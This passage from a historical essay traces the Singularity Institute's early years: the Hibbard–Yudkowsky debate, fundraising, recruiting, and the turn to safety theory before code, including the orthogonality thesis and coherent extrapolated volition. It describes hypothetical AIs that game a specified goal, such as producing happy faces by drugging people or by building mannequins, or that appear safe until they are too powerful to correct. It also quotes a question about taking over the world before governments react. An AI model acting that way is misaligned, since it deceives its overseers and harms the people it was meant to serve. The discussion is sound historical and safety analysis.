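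*Creating Friendly AI* suggests why he set the estimate so low. He thought that learning what was Friendly was probably harder than making an AI want to learn it. But any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning, so most of that work belonged to the 80 per cent. This is reasonable for facts about people, which an intelligent AI could pick up as it picks up other facts. The argument doesn't cover what the AI should count as an error in its own goals or whose corrections it should trust, which the programmers had to settle first and the book left vague. The estimate was also a one-line guess, made in an email, about three kinds of work that nobody had done.

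### Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had written a book on safe AI, criticized the design in May 2003. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) addressed both *Creating Friendly AI* and a short set of guidelines the Institute had drawn from it.

Two of Hibbard's objections concerned missing definitions. Under the guidelines, the AI was to judge whether the influences on its design were "valid" and its goals "mistaken", but neither the guidelines nor the book rigorously defined these words. The final definition of Friendliness required an AI to understand most of humanity in depth, which only a superintelligence could do, and nobody had specified what values should guide the AI until then. Hibbard feared that whoever paid for the AI would fill these gaps to suit themselves.

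Yudkowsky conceded most of this the next day. He called the book "confessedly incomplete" and agreed it was alarming that he did not have the full specification. He wrote that a finished theory would have to use only things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform, and would also have to specify how to teach the AI. Most of the 2001 design failed this standard, and he later abandoned the approach.

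Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky had built everything on reasoning about probabilities, when intelligence grows out of reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever has brought it reward. Yudkowsky answered that such learning follows from probability, and pointed to an example in the book. An AI that wants a loud noise has noticed that thunder follows lightning, and is 80 per cent sure that flashes of light cause noise. It flashes its screen and hears nothing. Because it expects a true hypothesis to fail only one time in twenty, its confidence falls to 17 per cent. If a noise gains it 100 points and a flash loses one, a second try is still worthwhile, but after another failure its confidence falls to 1 per cent and it gives up. It has learned from failure without anything like pain. Hibbard replied that this described one way for a machine to learn, but did not show that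 learning comes from reasoning. He said that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Hibbard's main objection was political. He expected AI to run first on computers that only rich organisations could afford, and thought those organisations would give it their own values, which were profit for companies and military power for governments. He believed only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make them build AI for everyone's benefit.

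Yudkowsky thought he had misidentified the danger. An AI would not do what its owner wanted unless someone had solved the problem of giving it goals at all, and he believed that anyone who understood the problem that well could also find a fair set of goals. People who competed over an AI's values without that understanding were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Inspectors could not help, because they could not tell from a design whether it was safe. He also said he could not write guidelines that would protect a project unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them themselves. This objection applied to the Institute's own guidelines as much as to a government's.

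Goertzel suggested that the two men disagreed mainly about speed. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades later, leaving time for the public to notice and for governments to act. A hard takeoff lasting hours would leave no time for either.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds, and Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May. Any learning machine that could perform more than about 10^15 operations a second would have to start with a single value, human happiness. Experts would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate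 modelled on the one for nuclear energy. In a looser version, licensed private projects would have to include inspectors on their design teams and prove that their designs complied.

This was a real answer to the challenge, but the threshold would not have covered the Institute, because Yudkowsky's January 2001 estimate for a seed AI was ten to a hundred times lower. Hibbard acknowledged the general problem and listed a human-level AI on a small computer among the "wild cards" that could upset his scheme.

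Yudkowsky objected to the value itself, arguing that an AI that wanted to see happy faces and hear happy voices could get them by drugging everyone, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people, and by then nobody could stop it. Hibbard quoted the objection in his reply and answered that only a crude machine would behave like this. He said an intelligent one would learn that human happiness depends on family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

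Hibbard's answer is weak, partly because four days earlier, while defending his scheme against another objection, he had written that values and intelligence were independent. If so, a more intelligent AI would know more about families and freedom, but it would use that knowledge to produce whatever its recogniser scored as happiness. Yudkowsky repeated the point in 2006, using the example of molecular smiley faces. *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence's recogniser would be far too accurate for pictures to fool it. Greater accuracy might rule out the pictures, but it would not rule out the drugs, because a drugged person's smile is real.

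Hibbard had a stronger argument when he said that Yudkowsky could make this kind of objection to any value definite enough to program, and had avoided it in his own work only by leaving Friendliness undefined. Neither man had a goal that was both precise enough to write down and safe to give to a superintelligence. A regulator who demanded proof of safety in 2003 would therefore have had to refuse every application. Hibbard's licensing system would have worked as a ban, which Hibbard considered impossible to enforce.

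Yudkowsky and Hibbard never agreed about who should decide. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". In May 2006 Hibbard sent the organisers of the first Singularity Summit *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Hibbard (2006) asked whether, if Yudkowsky rejected government action, the Institute meant to build the AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react". The January 2000 plan had proposed something close to that.

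## Money and the search for programmers, 2002 to 2005

The Institute struggled to pay its only researcher for most of the time it was arguing with Hibbard over his fear that it would build a superintelligence before governments could react.

The Atkinses had paid Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. When they withdrew their support in November 2002, he estimated that he would need $32,000 a year to live as before, which implies the housing was worth about $8,000 a year. Another donor had given enough for four months, to the end of February 2003. After that he planned to live on his savings for as long as he safely could, then find a job that left him some energy for the Institute's work. He said he would consider taking a job a failure, because nobody could realistically do the Institute's work part-time.

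The Atkinses' decision did not affect the Institute's general fund. But Yudkowsky was one of the Institute's directors, and it had a voluntary policy of paying his fellowship only from donations that donors had released for that purpose. In principle, it could have spent the general fund on a second programmer while Yudkowsky, the first, ran out of money.

Yudkowsky expected little from large foundations. He thought their interests were too narrow, their decisions too slow, and their committee members "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He hoped instead for a small foundation or a rich individual who could decide quickly.

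Yudkowsky was still looking eighteen months later. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) announced a drive to raise "a subsistence salary" for him. Major donors would first pledge a total of $10,000 to match what other people then gave over 90 days. At most, the drive would raise $20,000, enough for ten months of the old stipend or seven and a half months at $32,000 a year. When the bulletin went out on 18 May, the Institute had one pledge, of $2,000.

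The bulletin also listed the donors for March and April. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200, and two other people $200 each. Five monthly donors gave a total of $280 a month, three of them $10 each. If the list is complete and the monthly donors paid both times, the Institute received about $9,200 in two months, three-quarters of it from Evans. At that rate the Institute would have needed five and a half years to raise the $300,000 that Yudkowsky had wanted in the Plan for a secure start with two people, and about 1,800 years to raise the $100 million that he thought might be enough to beat the deadline.

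### What the tax returns show

The Institute's returns back to 2000 are on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* page. Brandon Reinhart, who was deciding whether to donate, reviewed those for 2002 to 2009 and found that the Institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008 (*SIAI—An Examination*, 2011). A charity that can pay people only when donations arrive will rarely overspend, so this record is less impressive than it sounds. At the end of 2004 the Institute had about $32,450, almost exactly enough for one year of the fellowship at the rate Yudkowsky had asked for.

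The figures for 2005 contain a mistake, but they allow a rough estimate of that year's income. The 2005 return shows the Institute ending the year with $165,284, but the 2006 return shows it starting with $95,105. According to Reinhart, the Institute had forgotten to subtract about $70,000 of its costs from the first figure. If so, its balance before those costs rose by about $133,000 in 2005, and its income must have been at least that much, more than twice the rate of spring 2004.

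The first large sum came that winter. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and according to Timelines the drive reached that limit. It therefore raised $200,000 in two months, about 22 times what the Institute had received in March and April 2004. Yudkowsky had counted on a donor like Thiel when he wrote the Plan six years earlier.

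The returns give less detail about what the Institute bought with its money. It paid Yudkowsky through grants until 2005 and gave him a salary from 2006. Reinhart's earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), quotes the purpose of the 2002 to 2004 grants as work "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity", to AI or to Friendly AI. That description is broad enough to cover a program, a mathematical theory or an essay on how to think.

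### "Extremely bright programmers"

On 30 April 2003, two months after the stopgap money was due to run out, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on "the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality". Timelines summarises the message.

A book about rationality was an indirect way to recruit programmers, but it suited the Institute, which was little known and wanted very unusual people. If one programmer in ten thousand was good enough, and one in a thousand knew of the Institute and shared its aims, then only one in ten million would meet both conditions, assuming the two were unrelated. The Institute could do little about how many programmers were good enough, but a popular book might increase the number who knew of it and shared its aims, and might appeal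 most to the sort of person it was looking for.

Recruiting through writing was also very slow. In 2003 Yudkowsky published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, and in January 2005 he published a longer essay on what counts as an explanation. The book most likely became the long series of blog posts that he finished in April 2009. The Institute reported that year that LessWrong, the site that grew out of the posts, was "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and that many of the Institute's visiting fellows had found it through the site. But those fellows came to write talks and papers, and by then six years had passed since the appeal for programmers.

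Anyone who wanted to apply sooner could read *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, a page on the SL4 list's wiki. The May 2004 bulletin directed candidates there for the requirements. Emerson summarized them as expertise in software engineering and cognitive science and a commitment to bringing about the Singularity, and added that "we need the very best we can find".

The page itself was more discouraging. One reader later recalled several pages explaining that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, followed by the remark that the team would "probably, but not definitely, end up working in Java". The remark irritated the reader, probably because Java was the everyday language of business software. It also suggests that Yudkowsky had completely given up on Flare, the programming language he had once wanted to create before anything else, and no longer cared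 much which language the team used.

Yudkowsky also applied the standard in person. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he describes having trouble explaining to a pleasant and eager volunteer for Friendly AI work that the man "didn't have a hope". The volunteer answered that if a master's degree in chemistry did not show enough intelligence, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone to help him. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people find it hard to distinguish levels of ability above their own. If that is true, he too would have had trouble recognising a candidate much better than himself, and he had no working project on which to try people out.

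The page's tone probably discouraged some good applicants. Someone later reported on LessWrong that more than one brilliant and capable person had never contacted the Institute because they weren't sure they were good enough. Such a page is likely to put off people with accurate doubts about their ability, while overconfident people apply anyway.

By 2004 Yudkowsky was looking for a handful of people who might not exist. The January 2000 plan had called for thousands of ordinary programmers to write modules for their employers. He had thought then that the main talent behind Eurisko was a willingness to write every feature it needed.

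The higher standard is good evidence that he now thought building a safe seed AI with a small team was extremely hard, but it shows little about how much of that difficulty he attributed to making the AI intelligent and how much to making it safe. He may have wanted better programmers because the job allowed no second attempt, even if he didn't think AI itself had become much harder to build. The change of plan in 2000 had also removed the outside companies, so the few people who remained had to do more.

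### The bulletin of May 2004

Emerson had been executive director for ten weeks when he sent the bulletin. Only one of its sixteen items reported on the AI project, and most of the others concerned publicity, donations or volunteers. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, had become advocacy director in April. Volunteers met in an online chat room every Sunday evening. The most urgent job was *3 Laws Unsafe*, a website that would argue that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would not make an AI moral. It was timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* on 16 July, and the Institute still needed people to design it, write for it and promote it.

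The AI project was nevertheless "the centerpiece" of the Institute's efforts. The aim was still to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, a Friendly seed AI. The Institute said its theoretical framework was derived from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* but was "much more comprehensive and sophisticated", and was "close to completion".

Nobody outside the institute could check whether the framework was nearly complete. Timelines lists no new paper on the architecture between April 2002 and the bulletin. The 2002 paper had left out a general way for the AI to store its concepts. Yudkowsky considered this the fundamental challenge, so a nearly complete framework would have needed a solution. He may have had one in his notes. But he had announced in May 2000 that the theory of general intelligence had arrived, and he had rewritten it twice since then.

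The theory of Friendliness was further behind. Emerson described *Creating Friendly AI* as an informal precursor to a formal theory on which the Institute had made strong progress, but wrote that "a great deal of work remains to be done". The Institute would not start until that work was finished. Its policy was not to begin any project with a major potential for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, until someone had "proven that the net result will be a positive one" for everyone.

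Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet. In the earlier example of the race with nanotechnology, rushing was worthwhile if a hurried AI had more than a 60 per cent chance of turning out well. Someone who insists on proof must wait until that chance is close to 100 per cent, whatever the danger from other technologies in the meantime. The institute's rule was also a sharp change from the Plan, where Yudkowsky had written four years earlier that humanity could not afford to be picky about its Singularity.

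The standard was probably looser in practice. Elsewhere, the same bulletin required only that the theory be "sufficiently complete" for the project to begin responsibly. The bulletin does not explain what would count as a proof or who would check it, and the Institute had only one researcher working on the theory. The decision to start would most likely have depended on when Yudkowsky was satisfied with the theory.

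In a list of common questions in the bulletin, the Institute gave several reasons for choosing AI over brain implants and other routes to greater intelligence. Among them were that a serious AI project needed fewer resources to start and offered more benefit from interim successes. The rule also weakened the second of these reasons, because a project that it kept from starting could not have interim successes.

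The Institute could not start building, but it thought it was close enough to begin forming the development team. The team had two confirmed members, and the bulletin named only Yudkowsky. The other was probably Michael Wilson, who became an associate the following month and appears in the donor list with a gift of $200. In January 2000, Yudkowsky had worried about running "just another AI project with one or two researchers". Volunteers who met the standard might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time, but the bulletin does not mention a salary for them.

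### Why nobody started coding

The Institute had an obvious motive for calling it irresponsible to build an AI that it could not afford, but the rule also made it harder to raise money. Yudkowsky had wanted to build Flare first partly because donors like to see a success, and a charity that had begun to write the first artificial general intelligence would have appealed to them more easily than one still working on a theory. He also seems to have disliked the delay. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that in 2001 he had "flinched away from not being able to say, 'I'm ready to start coding'". He wrote this years later, but it is unflattering to him, which is some reason to believe it.

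By May 2004 the rule was enough to stop the main project, with or without money. A $300,000 donation could have paid three people $32,000 a year for three years, but they would have had to work on Friendliness until the theory was ready. If the theory had been ready, Yudkowsky and his one colleague could have started the project without new money, at least for as long as they could live on what they had. The first milestones, from August 2001, called for slow work with a simulated billiard table and a few hand-written concepts. Two people could have started that work, though with little hope of finishing it.

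For the first two years, the lack of people is a better explanation. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought the Institute could fill gaps in the safety design as it went, provided it stayed ahead of the AI, so a programmer could have written the billiard table in 2001. Nobody did, because the only full-time worker was writing the book and then the paper on the architecture, and the Institute had no money to hire anyone else. Losing the Atkinses' support made this worse, but that support had only ever covered one modest stipend.

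Even in 2004 the rule allowed some programming. A program that learns to recognise three billiard balls has no major potential for existential risk, and it could have shown whether part of the nearly complete framework worked. The Institute may have seen no point in testing parts of a design that the theory of Friendliness might change. Or Yudkowsky may have had no time, since he was the only person working on the theory and also wanted to write a book. If so, the rule and the shortage of people together left him unable to do anything else, because he had to finish the theory first and had nobody to share the work.

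Caution probably made the shortage worse in another way, because the more dangerous Yudkowsky thought a mistake would be, the better his programmers had to be, which left fewer candidates. Such people could also earn far more elsewhere. Reinhart noted in 2011 that even Yudkowsky, by then on a proper salary, could have made a fair amount more as a software developer in private industry, and warned that the Institute would have to deal with the cost of hiring top programmers.

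Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Institute's income had clearly grown by 2005, but Reinhart's list of its achievements for that year consists entirely of writing and talks. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000, more than the Plan had asked for to fund its first three years, and the Institute still did not begin a seed AI of its own. It also lacked the people, and in 2012 *Building toward a Friendly AI team* was still setting out steps by which the Institute might assemble such a team.

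## Why safety theory came to be put before building

In 1999 Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find the right goals by itself, so he thought a Singularity needed builders and hardly any safeguards. He began to give up this belief around 2000, when he decided that somebody had to work on making the AI safe. Around the end of 2002 he went further and decided that nobody should write any code until they had a precise theory of how to make the AI safe, a rule that stopped the project in 2004.

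Yudkowsky told this story in a series of autobiographical essays in autumn 2008. He wrote them from memory, at least six years after most of the events, so they need checking against what he wrote at the time.

### Why he left the goals to the AI

Yudkowsky's early messages and the Plan show how little he worried that a seed AI might turn on humanity. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed the argument behind this confidence, which he dated to 1997:

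1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, no choice is better or worse than any other, so this possibility can be ignored.
3. If something does matter, humans have failed to agree on what it is, and a superintelligence could find out.
4. Once it had found out, it would act accordingly.

The second step compares expected values. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that anything matters, and that if something does, building a superintelligence is worth 80 points and not building one is worth 30. The expected values are 0.8 for building and 0.3 for not building. If the chance is 99 per cent, they are 79.2 and 29.7. Building has the higher expected value both times because the case where nothing matters adds zero to each side.

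The argument was also an answer to the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. By this reasoning, anyone who feared this had to mean either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the AI could not be wrong.

The fourth step is weak because Yudkowsky assumed that if something was right, the reasons for it would motivate any mind that understood them. He left out a third possibility, that some outcomes matter enormously to people but a machine could know this and have no reason to care. This possibility does not cancel out of the calculation, because people lose everything if somebody builds such a machine.

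The argument explains why Yudkowsky was so confident in the Plan. The case for rushing depended on how likely a hurried AI was to turn out well, and he thought he could almost prove that it would.

He also had a less abstract reason. In a message to the SL4 list on 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky recalled that his parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about people, and arguing against them primed him to make the opposite mistake about AI, which was to assume that intelligence would make it moral. People have argued one another out of practices such as slavery, which gives that belief some support, but those who changed their minds already had some sympathy and sense of fairness for the arguments to work on. An AI would have neither unless its programmers supplied them.

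### The first doubt, in 2000

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky began to work on safety without giving up his old argument. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Under his theory, it would not be wrong to ignore them in a meaningless world. But these people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of humanity fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and would presumably rather not die. He felt that Atkins should get what Atkins believed he was paying for.

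Yudkowsky therefore set out to design a fallback morality for the AI to use if it found no goals by pure logic. He thought he was patching a small hole in a nearly perfect theory. The work mattered more than his reason for doing it, because for the first time he had to think about how to put goals into a program.

An earlier document, Yudkowsky's May 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, supports the date. In it he wrote that he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty. He was twenty from September 1999 to September 2000. If Atkins was already paying for the Institute when the doubt arose, the doubt probably arose in the summer of 2000, around when the Institute was founded. The Institute had a draft safety design by April 2001.

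This decision that safety needed work changed the plan very little. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him admit a 10 per cent chance that his old theory was wrong, and later a 20 per cent chance, without changing course. In the nanotechnology example, rushing was worth 0.5 and waiting 0.3 if every hurried AI turned out well. A 10 per cent chance of disaster reduced the value of rushing to 0.45, and a 20 per cent chance reduced it to 0.4. Doubts of this size made safety work worthwhile but still left a strong case for hurrying.

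In the same essay, he recalls that he still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money. His messages from the time match this, including his January 2001 reply to Samantha Atkins.

### The argument that ended the old belief

Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the decisive idea came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. After he published the draft of his paper on the levels of the mind in April 2002, a reader named Emil Gilliam had asked whether his AI was too much like a human. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could probably never build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it as they built it. He still thought of an AI as an improved person, which made it natural to suppose that it would have better morals.

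The story involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome. Suppose the effect guarantees that a letter arrives by noon. The letter can arrive by then only if the van is on time, and the van can be on time only if the road is clear, so the road is clear. The effect involves no desire for the letter to arrive. If the road could be clear only because an accident had killed everyone who would have been driving on it, that accident would have happened.

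Yudkowsky had previously contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The imaginary device gave him a third example, and he looked for what the three had in common. He concluded that each was an "optimization process" that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which sounds almost the same. But talk of goals suggests someone who has them. It is then easy to say that a wise agent would question its goals or realise that its programmers had meant something else, though nobody would expect the device with the letter to do either.

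An AI could work in a similar way, taking in information, using a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action, scoring the results with a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), and taking the action with the highest score. Suppose one plan would make a million paperclips and leave everyone alone, while another would make a billion billion paperclips and take the planet apart. An AI that scores outcomes by the number of people alive will choose the first plan, and one that scores them by the number of paperclips will choose the second. Both AIs predict the same results. More intelligence would help the second AI make better predictions and find plans that produce more paperclips, but it would not change the scoring. Philosophers now call the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal the orthogonality thesis.

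Yudkowsky then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is presumably because the AI was supposed to look for the meaning of life, and tools would be useful whatever that meaning was. If it never found one, it would keep making tools.

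### How many designs would be dangerous

The paperclip example refutes the claim that every superintelligence would be good, because one exception is enough. It doesn't show that most designs would be dangerous, because that depends on how many things a utility function has to get right.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagined human motives as a sum of 245 parts. A programmer who gave an AI ten moral principles would at best transfer ten of the parts, and the AI would ignore the rest. It might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. If a programmer had a 99 per cent chance of getting each part right, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all 245 right would be about 8.5 per cent. The number of parts was only an illustration, and some mistakes, such as a slightly wrong idea of humour, would be disappointing but much less serious than leaving out concern for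 human life, which would be catastrophic.

The chance that a real project will build a dangerous AI differs from the proportion of possible designs that are dangerous, because programmers do not choose designs at random and would be trying to make the AI care about people. The argument shows that if they failed, they could not count on the AI's intelligence to make up for it, but it does not show how likely they were to fail.

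A reader signing as Roko objected that minds need not work by maximising a utility function. Human minds did not seem to, and Roko had seen no evidence that minds that rewrote themselves would come to work that way. Roko also warned that people might be so attracted by the simplicity of the mathematics that they forced human values into a form that did not suit them. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that Roko's mind surely tried to steer the future towards outcomes Roko preferred. Yudkowsky agreed that humans were not maximisers, but thought "the insight is the insight".

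Roko's objection is a good reason not to treat every AI as a perfect maximiser. It does little to support the old belief, because an AI that pursues its goals imperfectly can still have goals that take no account of people. It does more to weaken the conclusion that the smallest error in the goals would be fatal, because that conclusion assumes the AI pursues them without limit.

### Dating the second step

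*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts the realisation in "late 2002". In the essay about the story, Yudkowsky says he remembers the important events but is not sure of their order, "let alone what year". A reader who had followed his work at the time commented that most of it had happened about a year earlier. That reader's memory was also unreliable, because they dated the safety book to late 2000 or early 2001, but the Institute published the finished version in June 2001.

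Judging by documents from the time, Yudkowsky most likely changed his mind between February 2002 and May 2003, which is consistent with a date of late 2002. In February 2002 he still guessed that Friendliness would take 10 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view he describes in the essays. By May 2003 he was using that view to argue against Hibbard's proposal.

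In another message, on 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, and offered to share his ideas if anyone would provide at least $100 million a year. A commenter on the *Folly* essay quoted the message and wondered whether Yudkowsky had been reconsidering AI as the best route. The message doesn't show that he had, because he went on to say that humanity was not paying enough attention to support such work, while Moore's Law "goes on ticking".

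### From safety work to theory before code

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected to fill the gaps in his safety design while the Institute built the AI. He recalls in the *Folly* essay that by the end of 2002 he believed he had to say "I'm not ready to write code". Three further beliefs led him to stop. Without them, he could have accepted everything about optimization processes and still gone on as before, with more caution.

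Yudkowsky thought testing could not find the worst errors because, as he later told Hibbard, an AI with the wrong goal might seem to work well until it was too powerful to correct. The programmers would therefore need to know in advance why the design would work.

He also thought small risks would add up as the AI rewrote itself. In the message of December 2004, he said he now had to use only algorithms he understood, fit them all into a complete theory, and avoid "probabilistic self-modification", in which each change is only likely to be safe. Suppose each change has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals. After 50,000 changes, the number at which the 2001 safety design would have stopped the AI, the chance that the goals have survived is about 0.7 per cent. If the risk per change is one in a billion, that chance is better than 99.99 per cent. Programmers could hardly establish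 a risk that low by testing the program, so Yudkowsky wanted something closer to a mathematical proof for each change.

His last reason was about how to judge a risk. He had argued for years that his project was the best one available and that time was short, but he now thought neither point was relevant to whether the AI would kill everyone. The message of December 2004 makes much the same point: "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". In the essay, he wrote that he had never really felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even after he accepted in principle that the project could fail.

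Legg raised two objections in 2008. He thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky would probably not be first. Yudkowsky answered that "FAI problems are AGI problems", meaning that a theory of Friendliness was a theory of how to build a particular kind of AI, not a part to add at the end. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there was no point in getting to a bad outcome sooner.

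Yudkowsky explains in his reply why theory and design belong together, but not how he would find mistakes in a theory he could not test. Nesov is right about a project that is sure to fail, but a hurried project might have some chance of building a safe AI. Suppose a careful project has an 80 per cent chance of building a safe AI but only a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, while a hurried one has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If nobody else's AI would be safe, the careful project has an 8 per cent chance of saving the world. The hurried project does better only if its AI has more than a 16 per cent chance of being safe. Yudkowsky had come to believe that the real chance was close to zero, which would make even a slow project with little hope of finishing first the better choice.

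### The goal as restated in 2004

Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in the same month as the bulletin that announced the rule against starting. The paper updated the part of the theory about what the AI should try to do. He ranked choosing that goal second in difficulty among three problems. He considered it "relatively straightforward", in theory, to keep a goal unchanged while an AI rewrites itself. He thought the hardest problem was specifying any goal that would not lead the AI to kill everyone.

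Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "decision" is to ask for box A. His "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

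In his extended version of the idea, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, and were more like the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would conclude that killing Steve was not part of Fred's volition. It would also work out how people's views would develop as they lived and argued with one another, because nobody forms opinions alone.

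The AI would do this for all of humanity and act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it hesitate:

- "Spread" is unpredictability. The AI may be unable to tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- "Muddle" is self-contradiction. Fred may complain if he gets the banana and complain if he doesn't.
- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is now.

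The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need much stronger agreement to do something than to prevent it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying any that already exists.

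Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what kind of AI, if any, humanity would want, and might then replace itself or shut down. He hoped this would avoid fixing the programmers' opinions in place for ever. As a further check, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted result and approve or reject it before the AI acted.

Hibbard had criticised the undefined terms in the earlier guidelines, and he thought the new theory was better in that respect. But in December 2005 he complained, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), that Yudkowsky was still discounting politics before the Singularity. Yudkowsky's paper had addressed who should control an AI mainly by asking programmers not to favour themselves.

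### Why a programmer could not implement it

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper was not a specification. He wrote that anyone who tried to program it with ordinary skills would find the task "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

The AI would need a detailed model of human minds, and of how each would change with more knowledge and more time to think. Only an AI with great general intelligence could build such a model. The programmers would have to build that AI first, and somehow give it the goal of answering this question before it had any other goal. The paper leaves the method to a technical theory that did not yet exist.

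The question itself was also incomplete. Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and expected to replace them. He gave no units for them and no rule for comparing them, so the eight points in the example above could equally have been five, and the smaller group would then have lost 50 to 60.

Another difficulty was the order of the steps. The AI was supposed to consider what Fred would want if he were wiser, and to let Fred define "wiser". It could not use the wiser Fred's definition, because it needed a definition before it could work out what the wiser Fred would be like. Yudkowsky's answer was to start with simpler changes, such as giving Fred more knowledge, and use the improved Fred's opinion in the next round. Different starting points might lead to different results, and he accepted that the programmers' choice of starting point could greatly change the future.

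He also saw that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and that the AI would then be creating and deleting people in the course of a calculation. He suggested asking him about this again in a year.

The paper was out of date two days after it was written. Yudkowsky realised that he had confused a good way to start with a pleasant world to live in, and he left the confusion in to show that he was still working on the idea. He warned that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He also worried that people would enjoy arguing about the results instead of working on the theory, so he announced that anyone who wanted to argue about the results on the SL4 list would first have to donate to the Institute, at $10 for 48 hours, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

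### Four dates for one change

Later accounts give different dates for the change. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's "coming of age" to 2000–2003. MIRI (2024), a strategy update, says the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that the organisation shifted its focus "around 2003". Emerson announced the policy against starting in a May 2004 bulletin. Longterm Wiki, citing Wikipedia, dates the shift to 2005, when Yudkowsky "became concerned about superintelligent AI risks".

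| Date | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2003 | The change in one man's beliefs, from the first doubt to its consequences |
| Around 2003 | The year safety became the Institute's main work, as it later remembered |
| 2004 | The publication of a rule that put the theory first |
| 2005 | Probably the Institute's move to California that February |

The first three are compatible, since a small organisation may well take a year or more to put its founder's private conclusion into a written policy. The last is too late to be when Yudkowsky became concerned, because by 2005 he had already written a book about safety, argued with Hibbard about it and restated the goal. The mistake makes it easy to misjudge the Institute, since it implies that nobody there considered the danger during five years of work on building an AI.

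### Memory and hindsight

Yudkowsky warned his readers not to rely too much on his memory. He could not bear to reread his old writing, and people who had been present had already corrected him once. He also wrote the essays to persuade other AI researchers to stop and think, and his story of learning a lesson would be more persuasive if his younger self seemed very foolish.

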